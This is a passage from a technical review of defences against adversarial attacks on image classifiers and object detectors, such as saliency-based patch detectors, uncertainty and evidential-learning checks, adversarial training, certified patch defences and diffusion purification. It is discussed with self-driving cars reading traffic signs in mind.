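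AmI, short for "Attacks meet Interpretability", is a 2018 defence that uses explanations to detect attacks on face recognition models. It looks for neurons tied to features such as eyes, noses and mouths, and builds a copy of the network that amplifies them and weakens the others. If the copy and the original identify different people, AmI flags the image. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced its detection rate to 0% on untargeted attacks, even with attacks not designed to evade it.

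Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, tried to reproduce AmI's original results with the published code. On one patch attack, AmI detected 19% of adversarial examples, compared with 97% in the original paper. The difference came from β, a setting that controls how strongly the copy amplifies the chosen neurons. Changing β from the default of 60 to 8 raised detection to exactly 97%. Other attacks needed different values, up to 19, and a defender doesn't know in advance which attack will be used.

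They then repeated Carlini's attack with β at 5. AmI flagged all 1,320 inputs that the face recogniser got wrong, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that it got right. Those 5,385 were failed attacks rather than ordinary photographs, so the false-alarm rate on clean faces may differ. Still, a detector that flags nearly every input will have a high detection rate, and the original evaluation couldn't have revealed this problem because its test set contained only adversarial examples.

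Ma and Ye also found that AmI's results changed with the operating system and the deep learning framework. AmI caught none of four attacked images on Linux with Caffe, and two of four on a Mac with PyTorch. This is weak evidence, because they counted only three or four attacked images in each set-up. They suspect the results differ partly because the face recogniser's accuracy varies between frameworks.

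### Finding a patch and covering it

Patches are a definite target for a saliency map. *Saliuitl* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) presents a system that detects patches, covers them and runs the model again. Its map is simpler than Grad-CAM because it only sums the activations of an early layer at each position, without using gradients or the predicted label.

Most patch finders treat everything above a single threshold as suspicious. Saliuitl applies 20 thresholds to the map. At each one, it counts the active cells and the clusters they form, and measures how spread out the clusters are. How these figures change as the threshold rises depends on whether the image contains a patch, and a small neural network learns to tell the difference. If the network detects a patch, the system starts at the highest threshold, fills in the pixels above it from their surroundings and classifies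 the image again. It keeps lowering the threshold until the label changes or it has covered half the image. For object detectors, the system looks for newly visible objects instead of a changed label.

| Test | Successful attacks reversed | Clean images spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classification, one patch | 97.4% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet classification, one patch | 88.7% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet classification, triangular patch | 50.7% | 6.1% |
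| Finding people (INRIA), one patch | 59.1% | 1.5% |
| Finding objects (Pascal VOC), one patch | 54.0% | 2.9% |

These numbers are somewhat optimistic because, for each row, Byrd Victorica and colleagues used whichever alarm threshold gave the best result, while a real defender has to choose one in advance. They tuned the rival defences too, so the comparison between systems is more reliable than the absolute numbers. Saliuitl beat nearly all the uncertified rivals. On the INRIA images, a certified method called Object Seeker reversed more of the single-patch attacks than Saliuitl (65.2%) and spoiled no clean images by this measure, but it often reported duplicate or non-existent objects.

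An adaptive attack on the INRIA images added the alarm score to the attacker's objective. As the attacker gave more weight to staying unnoticed, the alarm detected fewer patches, but the patches also became less successful at hiding people. The attack targeted the alarm but not the covering stage, so an attack on both might do better. The same patches also made most of the rival defences less effective, although the attacker had used no knowledge of those defences. Combining several patch finders may therefore add less protection than their separate scores suggest.

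Patch finders can also score well by covering too much of the image. *PAD* (2024), which describes one such defence, proposed measuring the share of patches that a defence covers by at least half, and acknowledged that a very large mask would score well. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *PAD*, counted an image as a false positive if the wrongly covered area exceeded 10% of the correctly covered area. By this standard, PAD covered too much in 88% to 93% of attacked images, depending on the patch, and another defence, NutNet, did so in 95% to 99.7%. More than half of the pixels that PAD covered were outside the patch, including parts of faces and shop windows.

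The usual score for object detectors did not show that PAD was covering parts of clean images. One detector scored 97.0% on these images with PAD and 97.1% without it, because a detector can often recognise a person from whatever part remains visible. But a car might misread a stop sign if PAD covers the word "STOP".

Jing and colleagues propose SATED, which asks a multimodal language model to find adversarial patches from a written description of what they look like. The model then checks whether each suspicious object belongs in the scene. Other models outline the patch and repaint the area. SATED found 65% to 85% of the patches and covered too large an area in 1% to 5% of images. Jing and colleagues report that an adaptive attack had almost no effect, but they give few details. The attacks on commercial vision-language models described earlier are a reason for caution, because SATED relies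 on a model of the same broad kind.

Researchers have tested patch defences in so many different ways that published scores are hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) offers a common benchmark, with 11 defences, 13 attacks and 94,000 images.

### Shaping what the model relies on

Saliency maps can also guide training, so the car doesn't have to compute a map for every frame while driving. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) used LIME in *Explainability-Guided Defense*. LIME hides different parts of an image, records how the model's score changes, and fits a linear formula whose coefficients show how much each part mattered.

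The method treats a feature as spurious if it meets any of three conditions: it has a large coefficient that a separate reference model doesn't support, small changes to it have a large effect on the score, or its coefficient varies a lot between slightly altered copies of the image. The method then masks the spurious features, adds a penalty to the loss for relying on them, and trains the model on adversarial examples from a one-step attack. After each round, it computes new explanations and repeats these steps.

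On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.01 rose from 44.1% to 71.4%. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 23.1% to 42.0%. The budget is about 2.6/255, less than a third of the usual 8/255. More importantly, the procedure includes adversarial training, which improves robustness by itself. The reported comparison is with the unrefined model, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Measuring that would require a comparison with adversarial training alone.

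Some of the gain could also be gradient masking, because the penalty works by shrinking the gradients that PGD follows. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help settle this, but Wang and colleagues tested only PGD and the one-step attack. They also report 84.8% accuracy under the same PGD budget on CIFAR-10 images first degraded with noise, blur or simulated weather. This is higher than their accuracy on clean images under attack, which is hard to explain unless the two tests differed in some other way.

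### Forging the map

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM consist of differentiable steps, so an attacker can work out how each pixel affects both the explanation map and the label. In the formula for adaptive attacks given earlier, the alarm score s becomes the distance between the map and one that looks normal. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) uses a combined objective of this kind to attack classifiers and their explanations together.

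Avoiding gradients doesn't remove the problem. The survey by Baniecki and Biecek, which covers more than 50 papers, includes attacks that manipulate the maps of image classifiers by trial and error, without access to the model's internals. It also includes many attacks that change the map but not the label. If the car rejects any image with an odd map, such an attack can cause false alarms.

Liang and colleagues noticed that patches which hide people from YOLO stand out strongly on the Grad-CAM map for "person". As a defence, they painted the 15% of pixels with the highest scores grey, and YOLO then found the person in 46 of 50 attacked images and all 50 clean ones. In the same paper, they optimised the patches to keep their Grad-CAM scores low as well, and more than half of the adjusted patches evaded the defence.

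The rest still failed, which suggests that satisfying both aims makes the attack harder, although Liang and colleagues thought that more tuning would raise the success rate. The fall in attack success against Saliuitl also suggests this. A small patch must have a lot of influence to change the answer, and a saliency map is supposed to measure influence, so the two requirements partly conflict. This is the favourable case in the theory of evasion sets, where beating one check makes it harder to beat the other. The attacker has to exploit the difference between what the map measures and what influences the model. The faint changes to traffic signs hardly altered the map in the first place, so the attacker had little change to conceal.

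A defender can reduce that difference by measuring influence directly. Liang and colleagues also built a check that runs YOLO on a small region of the image and then on larger and larger ones. If YOLO detects a person in one region but not in a larger region that contains it, something in the added part must be hiding them. This check caught 48 of the 50 original patches and 47 of the 50 adjusted ones, with no false alarms on 100 clean images. However, they had optimised the adjusted patches against Grad-CAM, not this check. The check also took 1.5 seconds per image, during which the car travels 21 metres.

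### Making maps harder to forge

One response is to train the model so that small changes to an image can't alter its explanation map much. Researchers call this robust attribution. Baniecki and Biecek describe several versions, the earliest of which adds a penalty to the training loss whenever an attack can change the map. A later version also makes the model's predictions more robust. Some recent methods can certify that no change up to a given size will produce a misleading map.

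This protects well against attackers who want to cause false alarms. It is less clear that it helps catch misclassifications. If the map stays the same under any small change, it also stays the same when the change flips the label, so a detector that looks for unusual maps will miss the attack. The defender would have to check whether the map suits the label, for instance by flagging a map typical of stop signs that comes with the label Speed Limit 45.

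Another reply is to average the maps from several explanation methods. In an experiment that Baniecki and Biecek describe, an attacker successfully forged the map from one method, but the average of several others stayed closer to the original. However, that attacker targeted only one method, and an adaptive attacker would target the average, which is also differentiable if its parts are. Baniecki and Biecek also note that an attack on one gradient-based method can fool others, so the averaged methods may not be very independent of one another. For the car, each extra map also uses part of the 33 milliseconds available per frame.

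### What location adds

A confidence score is a single number, so even a reliable one can only show whether the car should distrust a frame as a whole. An explanation map can also show which part to distrust. The system can then cover that part and read the sign again, check whether the part lies on the sign at all, or show it to a person if there is time. With the toaster patch described earlier, covering the right region could leave a banana that the classifier recognises.

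This benefit depends on an accurate map, since a wrong one may lead the car to erase the part of the sign it needs. Even an accurate map helps less when stickers lie across the letters, because covering the stickers also covers some of the letters.

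## Tests of uncertainty estimates as a check for attacks

An uncertainty check rejects an image when the model's answer looks unreliable, whatever the reason. It doesn't need to be trained on examples of attacks, so it might catch kinds that nobody has tried yet. In tests, it has caught crude attacks but mostly missed strong ones, because those tend to make the model confident in its wrong answers.

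### Two kinds of uncertainty

A stop sign photographed from far enough away is a red smudge a few pixels wide. More training wouldn't help a model read it, because the information isn't in the image. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A clear photograph of a foreign sign contains all the information needed, but a model that never learned the design will still be uncertain, and this uncertainty is epistemic.

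The usual measures are based on entropy. For label probabilities p, the entropy is H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when every label has the same share. Suppose M slightly different versions of a model each give their own probabilities pₘ for an image, and p̄ is the average. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, give the standard way to split the total:

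H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the predictive entropy, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each version, which estimates the noise in the data. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. It measures how much the versions disagree, and so estimates epistemic uncertainty.

If every version gives Stop and Speed Limit 45 a probability of 50% each, the predictive entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. If half the versions give Stop a probability of 100% and the other half give Speed Limit 45 a probability of 100%, the predictive entropy and the mutual information are both 0.69.

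There are several ways to get the versions of the network. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each pass over an image uses a slightly different network. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed value for each, and the system draws M sets of values from it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most accurate way to compute that distribution, but it is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters. For larger networks, engineers use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution as closely as possible to the true one.

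Every version costs another pass. Feng and colleagues used 100 per prediction, which would leave the car a third of a millisecond for each.

### Confident errors

The versions can agree about an unfamiliar image, which weakens the argument that they should disagree about adversarial examples because these are unlike the training images. If every version gives Speed Limit 45 a probability of 1, both measures are zero, just as they are for a confident correct answer.

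PGD pushes the image towards that result. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so it keeps rising as that probability falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%. The lost probability goes to other labels, often nearly all of it to one. Because attacks transfer between similar models, the same change may also make most of the versions predict that label.

In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed an early detector based on dropout uncertainty. Feng and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner broke it that year. It also failed when He and colleagues attacked a stack of three detectors that included it.

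Smith and Gal revived the idea in 2018, reporting that epistemic uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout could help detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found several mistakes in the code, including cropping the comparison images wrongly and applying softmax twice (softmax is the step that turns scores into probabilities). With the mistakes corrected, the detector did no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

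Other researchers had claimed that Bayesian networks also classify attacked images correctly. Two papers reported 97.0% accuracy on handwritten digits under PGD for a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and 93.8% for one trained with variational inference. Feng and colleagues measured 2.2% and 0.07%, respectively. In the original tests, numerical overflow had set many gradients to zero, an accidental form of gradient masking.

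Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) also reported much better robustness in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, but they had made the attacks for an ordinary network. This static test measures how well attacks transfer between networks more than it measures robustness.

Feng and colleagues then ran their own detection tests. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, refused the most uncertain images at rates from 0% to 99% in steps of 1%, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images across those rates. If every attack succeeds, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random refusal scores 50%, and a detector that refuses every clean image before any attacked one scores 12.5%.

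| Images and method | One-step attack | PGD | PGD, then lower the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Digits, Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Digits, function-space variational inference | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space variational inference | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

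A score near 20% is much worse than chance. The models were usually more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, so a system using this check would refuse clean images more often than attacked ones. PGD caused this without targeting the uncertainty. The adaptive attack in the last column takes another 40 steps to lower the uncertainty, but on CIFAR-10 these steps could add little. This is the bad case for a stack, because the two evasion sets overlap so much that fooling the classifier thoroughly is nearly enough to pass the check as well.

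The high scores against the one-step attack help explain why the idea seemed promising, since some early studies used only attacks of that kind. These scores also overstate detection slightly, because the models still classified some of the attacked images correctly.

Feng and colleagues conclude that all the methods failed, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed above chance on digits even under the adaptive attack. On pictures of clothing, it fell to 41.3%. More exact Bayesian computation may therefore help somewhat, though not for a network as large as a car would need.

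### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

An attacker can also target the uncertainty score instead of the label. In another test, Feng and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of clothing, which a digit classifier should refuse to classify. Without an attack, all four Bayesian methods scored about 84% on the same scale. After PGD altered the clothing pictures to lower the uncertainty, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 47% and the other three methods scored between 15% and 20%. Most of the models then refused real digits before they refused the altered clothing.

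*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* presents an attack that instead raises the model's uncertainty, which makes the label sets produced by conformal prediction less useful. These sets contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, provided that new images resemble those used for calibration. If the car can only narrow a sign down to thirty possibilities, it has to treat the sign as unread, which may be the attacker's goal.

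Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that conformal prediction sets are uninformative under standard attacks unless the model has had adversarial training. The check therefore depends on the robust model and can't serve as an independent backup for it. Some versions of adversarial training can also make the check worse, because they raise robust accuracy but leave the model less able to rank its answers by certainty.

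### Evidential learning

Evidential learning needs only one pass. The network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, zero or more, for each of K labels. Adding 1 to each gives αₖ = eₖ + 1. These are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of label probabilities is. If S is the sum of all the αₖ, then

expected probability of label k = αₖ/S

uncertainty u = K/S

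With no evidence, every αₖ is 1, so S equals K and the uncertainty u is 1. With three labels and α = (40, 8, 8), S is 56, the first label has a probability of 71%, and u is 0.05.

This uncertainty measures only how little evidence there is. With α = (24, 24, 8), u is again 0.05, although the evidence supports the first two labels equally. *Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) therefore distinguishes vacuity, a lack of evidence, from dissonance, a conflict in the evidence.

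Researchers disagree about how meaningful the uncertainty estimates from evidential learning are. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes an attack detector for vision sensors, cites studies in which evidential learning improved detection. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) cites researchers who question whether it captures epistemic uncertainty at all. The method uses only one network, so it can't measure disagreement between versions, and an attacker can raise the "evidence" like any other output. In *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) attacked a digit classifier using a picture of clothing. As they strengthened the attack, the evidence rose until the classifier accepted the clothing as a digit.

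### Comparing altered copies

Their remedy, conflict-aware evidential learning (C-EDL), runs the same network on several copies of the image, five by default, made with small rotations, shifts and faint noise that shouldn't change the label. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) had already compared a model's confidence on transformed copies, and reported a best detection accuracy of 96.85%.

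C-EDL measures two kinds of conflict. One is variation between copies. If α for a label is 76 in one copy and 4 in another, the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 36, a ratio of 0.9. C-EDL averages this ratio over the labels. The other kind is contradiction within a copy, which is high when two labels have similar and large shares of the total. A formula combines both into a score C between 0 and 1. C-EDL then averages each αₖ over the copies and shrinks it:

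new αₖ = average αₖ × exp(−δC)

where δ sets how strongly conflict counts. If the average is (40, 8, 8) and the factor is 0.25, the result is (10, 2, 2). The first label still has a probability of 71%, but u rises from 0.05 to 0.21, which may be enough for the system to refuse the image.

The default settings can't produce a factor as low as 0.25. With δ = 1, the factor can't fall below exp(−1), or 0.37, even at maximum conflict. If the system uses total evidence as its alarm score, an attacker who raises the average evidence to 2.72 times the threshold will avoid detection however much the copies disagree.

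### What C-EDL achieved

The main test on handwritten digits used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1. Plain evidential learning accepted 52.2% of the attacked images, and C-EDL accepted 15.5%. Barker and colleagues describe a separate graph of the same attack as showing nearly 70% for the plain method and under 20% for C-EDL. They also tested CIFAR-10 images and photographs of flowers, with a budget of 0.1. Each cell below gives the shares of clean and attacked images accepted, in that order.

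| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain evidential learning | 96.6% / 52.2% | 67.3% / 20.0% | 63.7% / 13.6% |
| Averaging over copies, no conflict score | 94.9% / 16.4% | 60.5% / 2.4% | 51.7% / 6.9% |
| C-EDL | 94.2% / 15.5% | 54.7% / 1.3% | 47.5% / 1.9% |
| Smoothed evidential learning (median over noisy copies) | 96.1% / 48.8% | 65.6% / 3.3% | 61.7% / 11.6% |
| Relaxed evidential learning (fewer training assumptions) | 96.3% / 49.1% | 62.6% / 14.6% | 64.8% / 1.3% |

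On digits, nearly all the improvement came from averaging over the copies, although Barker and colleagues call the conflict adjustment highly important. The adjustment lowered the acceptance rate for attacked images by only another 0.9 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. It had a larger effect on flowers, where it also led the system to refuse more clean images.

C-EDL's advantage over rival methods also shrinks on harder images. On CIFAR-10, smoothed evidential learning accepted two percentage points more of the attacked images than C-EDL, but eleven points more of the clean ones. On flowers, relaxed evidential learning accepted fewer attacked images and more clean ones than C-EDL.

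C-EDL refused 45% of clean CIFAR-10 images and more than half of the clean flowers. Under Tramèr's rule, refusing a clean image is an error, so C-EDL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 55%. The plain method already refused a third of the clean images. The high refusal rates may be partly due to the classifier, a small network whose design was first used for digits.

The comparison on digits also depends on the threshold, which Barker and colleagues set using images that the model should refuse. The plain method accepted 52.2% of attacked images when the threshold was set with pictures of clothing, but only 7.8% when it was set with handwritten letters. With letters, it refused only four percentage points more of the clean digits. The attacked images may also have differed between the two tests, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. In their slides for *Robust Adversarial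 Quantification via Conflict-aware Evidential Deep Learning*, the 2026 conference version, Barker and colleagues give an AUROC of 0.966 for separating clean from attacked images with the plain method, and 0.983 with C-EDL. This suggests that the plain method separated the images better than the 52.2% result implies.

The attacks were fairly weak. If the attacker spreads an ℓ2 budget of 1 evenly over a digit image, each pixel changes by about 9 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, whereas Feng and colleagues allowed 76. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.1 spread evenly changes each colour value by less than half a step. The attacker can concentrate the change on fewer pixels, but the total is still small.

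Barker and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks in the 2025 paper either. They used PGD, the one-step attack, and random black and white pixels. An adaptive attacker would optimise the image over many rotated and shifted copies, so that all of them produce the same wrong label with plenty of evidence. Eykholt and colleagues had to do much the same to make their stickers work from a moving car. Stickers like theirs may therefore cause little conflict even if the attacker does not know about C-EDL.

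Digits are also a poor substitute for road scenes because each image shows one centred digit on a plain background, with no weather, shadows or other objects. Feng and colleagues note that many defences tested on digits have failed on harder images. The assumption that small changes preserve the label may not hold on the road either, where turning an arrow by 15 degrees could make it point towards a different exit.

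C-EDL's extra passes also make it slower. It took 5.1 seconds to process the digit test set, compared with 1.15 seconds for the plain method. At the same ratio, a network that needs 8 milliseconds per frame would need about 36, which is more time than the car has for each frame.

### Road scenes and unusual images

Object detectors and segmentation models, which label every pixel, can use the same estimates. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024), detection systems mostly use evidential learning to classify the regions that the detector proposes, while segmentation systems estimate uncertainty for each pixel. A map of uncertain pixels might show where a patch is. *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness* (Kazoom, Birman and Hadar, 2024) describes an earlier method by Chua and colleagues that uses uncertainty to locate patches so that the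 system can avoid or repair them.

Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, attacked a segmentation model with the one-step method. The overlap between the model's output and the correct regions, averaged over the classes, fell from 1.00 to 0.48 with an attack budget of 0.02 and to 0.10 with a budget of 0.10. They propose a detector for such attacks but don't report detection or false-alarm rates, and they don't test uncertainty estimates.

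Even a good uncertainty estimate can't show the car why an image is unusual. Fog, night, snow on a sign and a sign from another country can all make a model unsure. The C-EDL tests count refusing unfamiliar images as a success, which makes sense when a digit classifier is shown a shoe. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* tests how well methods separate ordinary CIFAR-10 images from versions with simulated damage such as blur, noise and fog. A method that flags every foggy image would do well on that test, but the car still has to read stop signs in fog.

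Neither Feng and colleagues nor Barker and colleagues measured false alarms in real fog or at night. Suppose a check flags 1% of frames in clear weather and 20% in fog, and that 5% of driving is in fog. The overall false-alarm rate is then just under 2%, which looks tolerable, but more than half the false alarms occur in fog, where the check flags six frames a second. Neighbouring frames look alike, so these false alarms are likely to come in long runs. The car could then miss a sign that it could have read from the other frames if the false alarms were scattered at random. The designer could relax the threshold when visibility is poor, but an attacker could then attack in fog, when the check is less strict.

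## Tests of robust training, robust architectures and input cleaning

Robust training, robust architectures and input cleaning are meant to produce the right answer despite an attack, whereas explanation and uncertainty checks are meant to detect it. Adversarial training has worked best against small changes to the input, and some architectures have provable guarantees against patches. Input cleaning helps ordinary classifiers somewhat, but it has mostly made robustly trained ones worse.

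### One step of adversarial training

One formula captures the aim of adversarial training, with θ standing for the model's parameters:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

In each training step, the inner loop described earlier attacks a batch of perhaps 128 labelled photographs, and the outer loop then adjusts θ slightly. Because this changes the model, the next batch needs new attacks. With ten PGD steps per batch, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

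The inner search only approximates the maximum. If it is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks.

### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, tests each one with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Auto-ART* (2026) lists. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a ratio of label scores that still gives a useful gradient when the model is extremely confident. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. When AutoAttack's designers re-tested more than 50 defences, they often measured robust accuracy more than ten points below the published figure.

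Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget (ℓ∞) | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Best robust accuracy | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Clean accuracy of the same model | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model | 99.5% | 91.0% |

The most robust models are therefore 5.9 and 12.2 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary ones. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

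The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and later work has changed the figures only slightly. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the last layer of a top CIFAR-10 model and measured 76.4% robust accuracy, up from 74.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer partly masks gradients, so Wang attacked it through two substitute models and with a gradient-free attack. The result isn't directly comparable with leaderboard scores.

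These scores also hold only for the stated perturbation budget. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested the top ImageNet model with plain PGD in *Keep It Real*. The model's accuracy was 65% at 4/255, 49% at 8/255 and 25% at 16/255.

Their tests also show why the choice of attack matters for combined systems. A leaderboard model that mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one scored 70.7% under PGD at 4/255, more than any other model they tested. But no ImageNet model on the leaderboard exceeds 62.1% under AutoAttack, so this model's score must be at least eight points lower under that stronger attack, unless the test images differed greatly in difficulty.

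RobustBench excludes models that randomise their answers, have zero gradients or run an optimisation for each input, because AutoAttack can overestimate their robustness. This rules out most of the cleaning methods below.

### What the architecture contributes

A convolutional network builds its features from small neighbourhoods of the image. Gupta and Passerone explain that a vision transformer splits the image into a sequence of pieces and uses a mechanism called attention to relate each piece to the others. The robustness of the two designs is hard to compare because researchers often train them differently. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares four adversarially trained models and notes that its older convolutional network had a shorter training schedule and weaker image augmentation than the other three.

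Models from the same group allow the cleanest comparison. Räber and colleagues tested four models by Liu and colleagues, again with PGD at 4/255. The large transformer scored 61.9% and the large convolutional network 60.5%, while the smaller versions scored 59.8% and 58.4% respectively. So the transformer design added about 1.5 points and the larger size about two. In two other model families, the larger model scored 2.3 and 3.7 points higher than the smaller one.

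Smaller design changes can matter as much. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a modified activation function raised a small adversarially trained network's accuracy under a combination of attacks by 5 points, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

None of this protects much against stickers. In a typical deep network of either kind, each final feature can depend on most of the image, so a small sticker can influence nearly all the features.

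### Architectures with a certificate against patches

PatchGuard, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2021, limits how far a patch's influence can spread. It uses a network in which each feature depends on only a small square of the image, called its receptive field. If the image is 224 pixels wide, the receptive fields are 17 pixels wide, and neighbouring fields start 8 pixels apart, the network has 26 × 26 = 676 features. A patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image, can affect at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 features in each direction, or 36 in all, which is about 5% of the total.

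Those 36 features can change the answer only by supplying unusually strong evidence for the wrong label. PatchGuard searches for a window of features with suspiciously strong evidence and removes it. An attacker who keeps the evidence weak enough to avoid removal has only limited influence, and the designer can calculate the worst case. However, a network limited to small squares of the image classifies poorly. On ImageNet, PatchGuard's clean accuracy was about 55%, and its certified accuracy against a patch of this size was about 26%.

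PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues published a year later, works with any classifier. It covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one mask completely hides the patch wherever the attacker puts it. Suppose three masks, A, B and C, are enough for an image of a stop sign, and the patch lies under A.

In the first round, the system classifies the image once with each mask. Mask A hides the sticker, so the classifier predicts Stop. With B or C the sticker is still visible, and the classifier predicts Speed Limit 45. Because the predictions differ, the system runs a second round on the minority prediction. It keeps mask A in place, adds each of the other masks in turn, and gets Stop every time. The system outputs a minority prediction if it stays the same under every second mask, so here it outputs Stop.

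The attacker can't use this rule to get a wrong minority answer accepted. If only mask C gives Speed Limit 45, the second round eventually adds mask A, which hides the sticker. The reading then becomes Stop, and the system rejects the minority answer. If all three first-round answers agree, they are correct, because the answer from mask A is correct.

The argument requires only that the classifier label the clean sign correctly under every pair of masks. No patch that fits under a mask can then change the output, whatever the attacker prints on it. On ImageNet, this condition held for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, and clean accuracy was 83.9%.

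The condition applies to the clean image, which the car never has once a sticker is on the sign. The certificate therefore gives a success rate over test images and can't guarantee a correct result on a particular frame. It also assumes a single patch of limited size, whereas Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers on their stop sign. Computing time is another problem. PatchCleanser normally uses 36 masks, so the car has less than a millisecond for each pass, even when all the first-round answers agree.

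DetectorGuard, by Xiang and Prateek Mittal, applies the idea to patches that hide objects from a detector. A patch-resistant classifier scans the scene and marks where it finds an object of any kind. If an ordinary detector has drawn no box at one of these places, the system raises an alarm.

If the detector draws a box where the classifier finds nothing, the system treats this as a classifier error and keeps the box. This one-sided rule makes the combination practical because the resistant classifier misses many objects, and those misses cause no false alarms. DetectorGuard lost less than one percentage point of clean performance. For some objects, the designers proved that no patch of the stated size would hide them without causing an alarm. However, the rule also means that a patch can make the detector see a non-existent object without causing an alarm.

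### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure, a 2022 defence, uses such a model to clean images, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls it the canonical method of this kind. DiffPure first adds random noise to the image, as randomised smoothing does, to drown out the attacker's changes. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier classifies the result. Some of the attack survives if too little noise is added, but the model may rebuild a different sign if too much is added.

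According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's designers measured 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack with estimated gradients. The estimates were the test's weak point, but an exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and storing them all can take more memory than a graphics processor has. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) questioned how accurate the estimates were and noted that most earlier tests had taken the shortcut of treating the cleaner as if it did nothing.

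In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) avoided the memory problem by saving only the image after each step and repeating the step's calculations when computing the gradient. This takes about twice as long but gives the exact gradient.

| Cleaner and test | Robust accuracy, approximate gradients | Robust accuracy, exact gradients |
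|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet with ResNet-50, 4/255 | 40.9% | 22% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet with WideResNet-50-2, 4/255 | 44.4% | 34% |
| Energy-based cleaner, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.8% | 6.1% |

The DiffPure figures in the middle column come from its designers, who used different test images. An attack that ignored the cleaner was far less effective than either method. It left DiffPure with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, at least twice the true figure.

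Randomness complicates these tests because the same image can get a different label each time the system cleans it. Du and colleagues therefore averaged over 50 cleaned copies of each image. This raised DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images from 89% to 93% but lowered its accuracy on attacked images from 45.7% to 42.8%, because averaging makes the system give its most common answer more consistently, whether that answer is right or wrong.

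The samples are small because the attacks take so much computation. Du and colleagues used 510 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, so the 22% could easily be off by eight points. *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which proposes another diffusion cleaner, used 512 images for the same reason.

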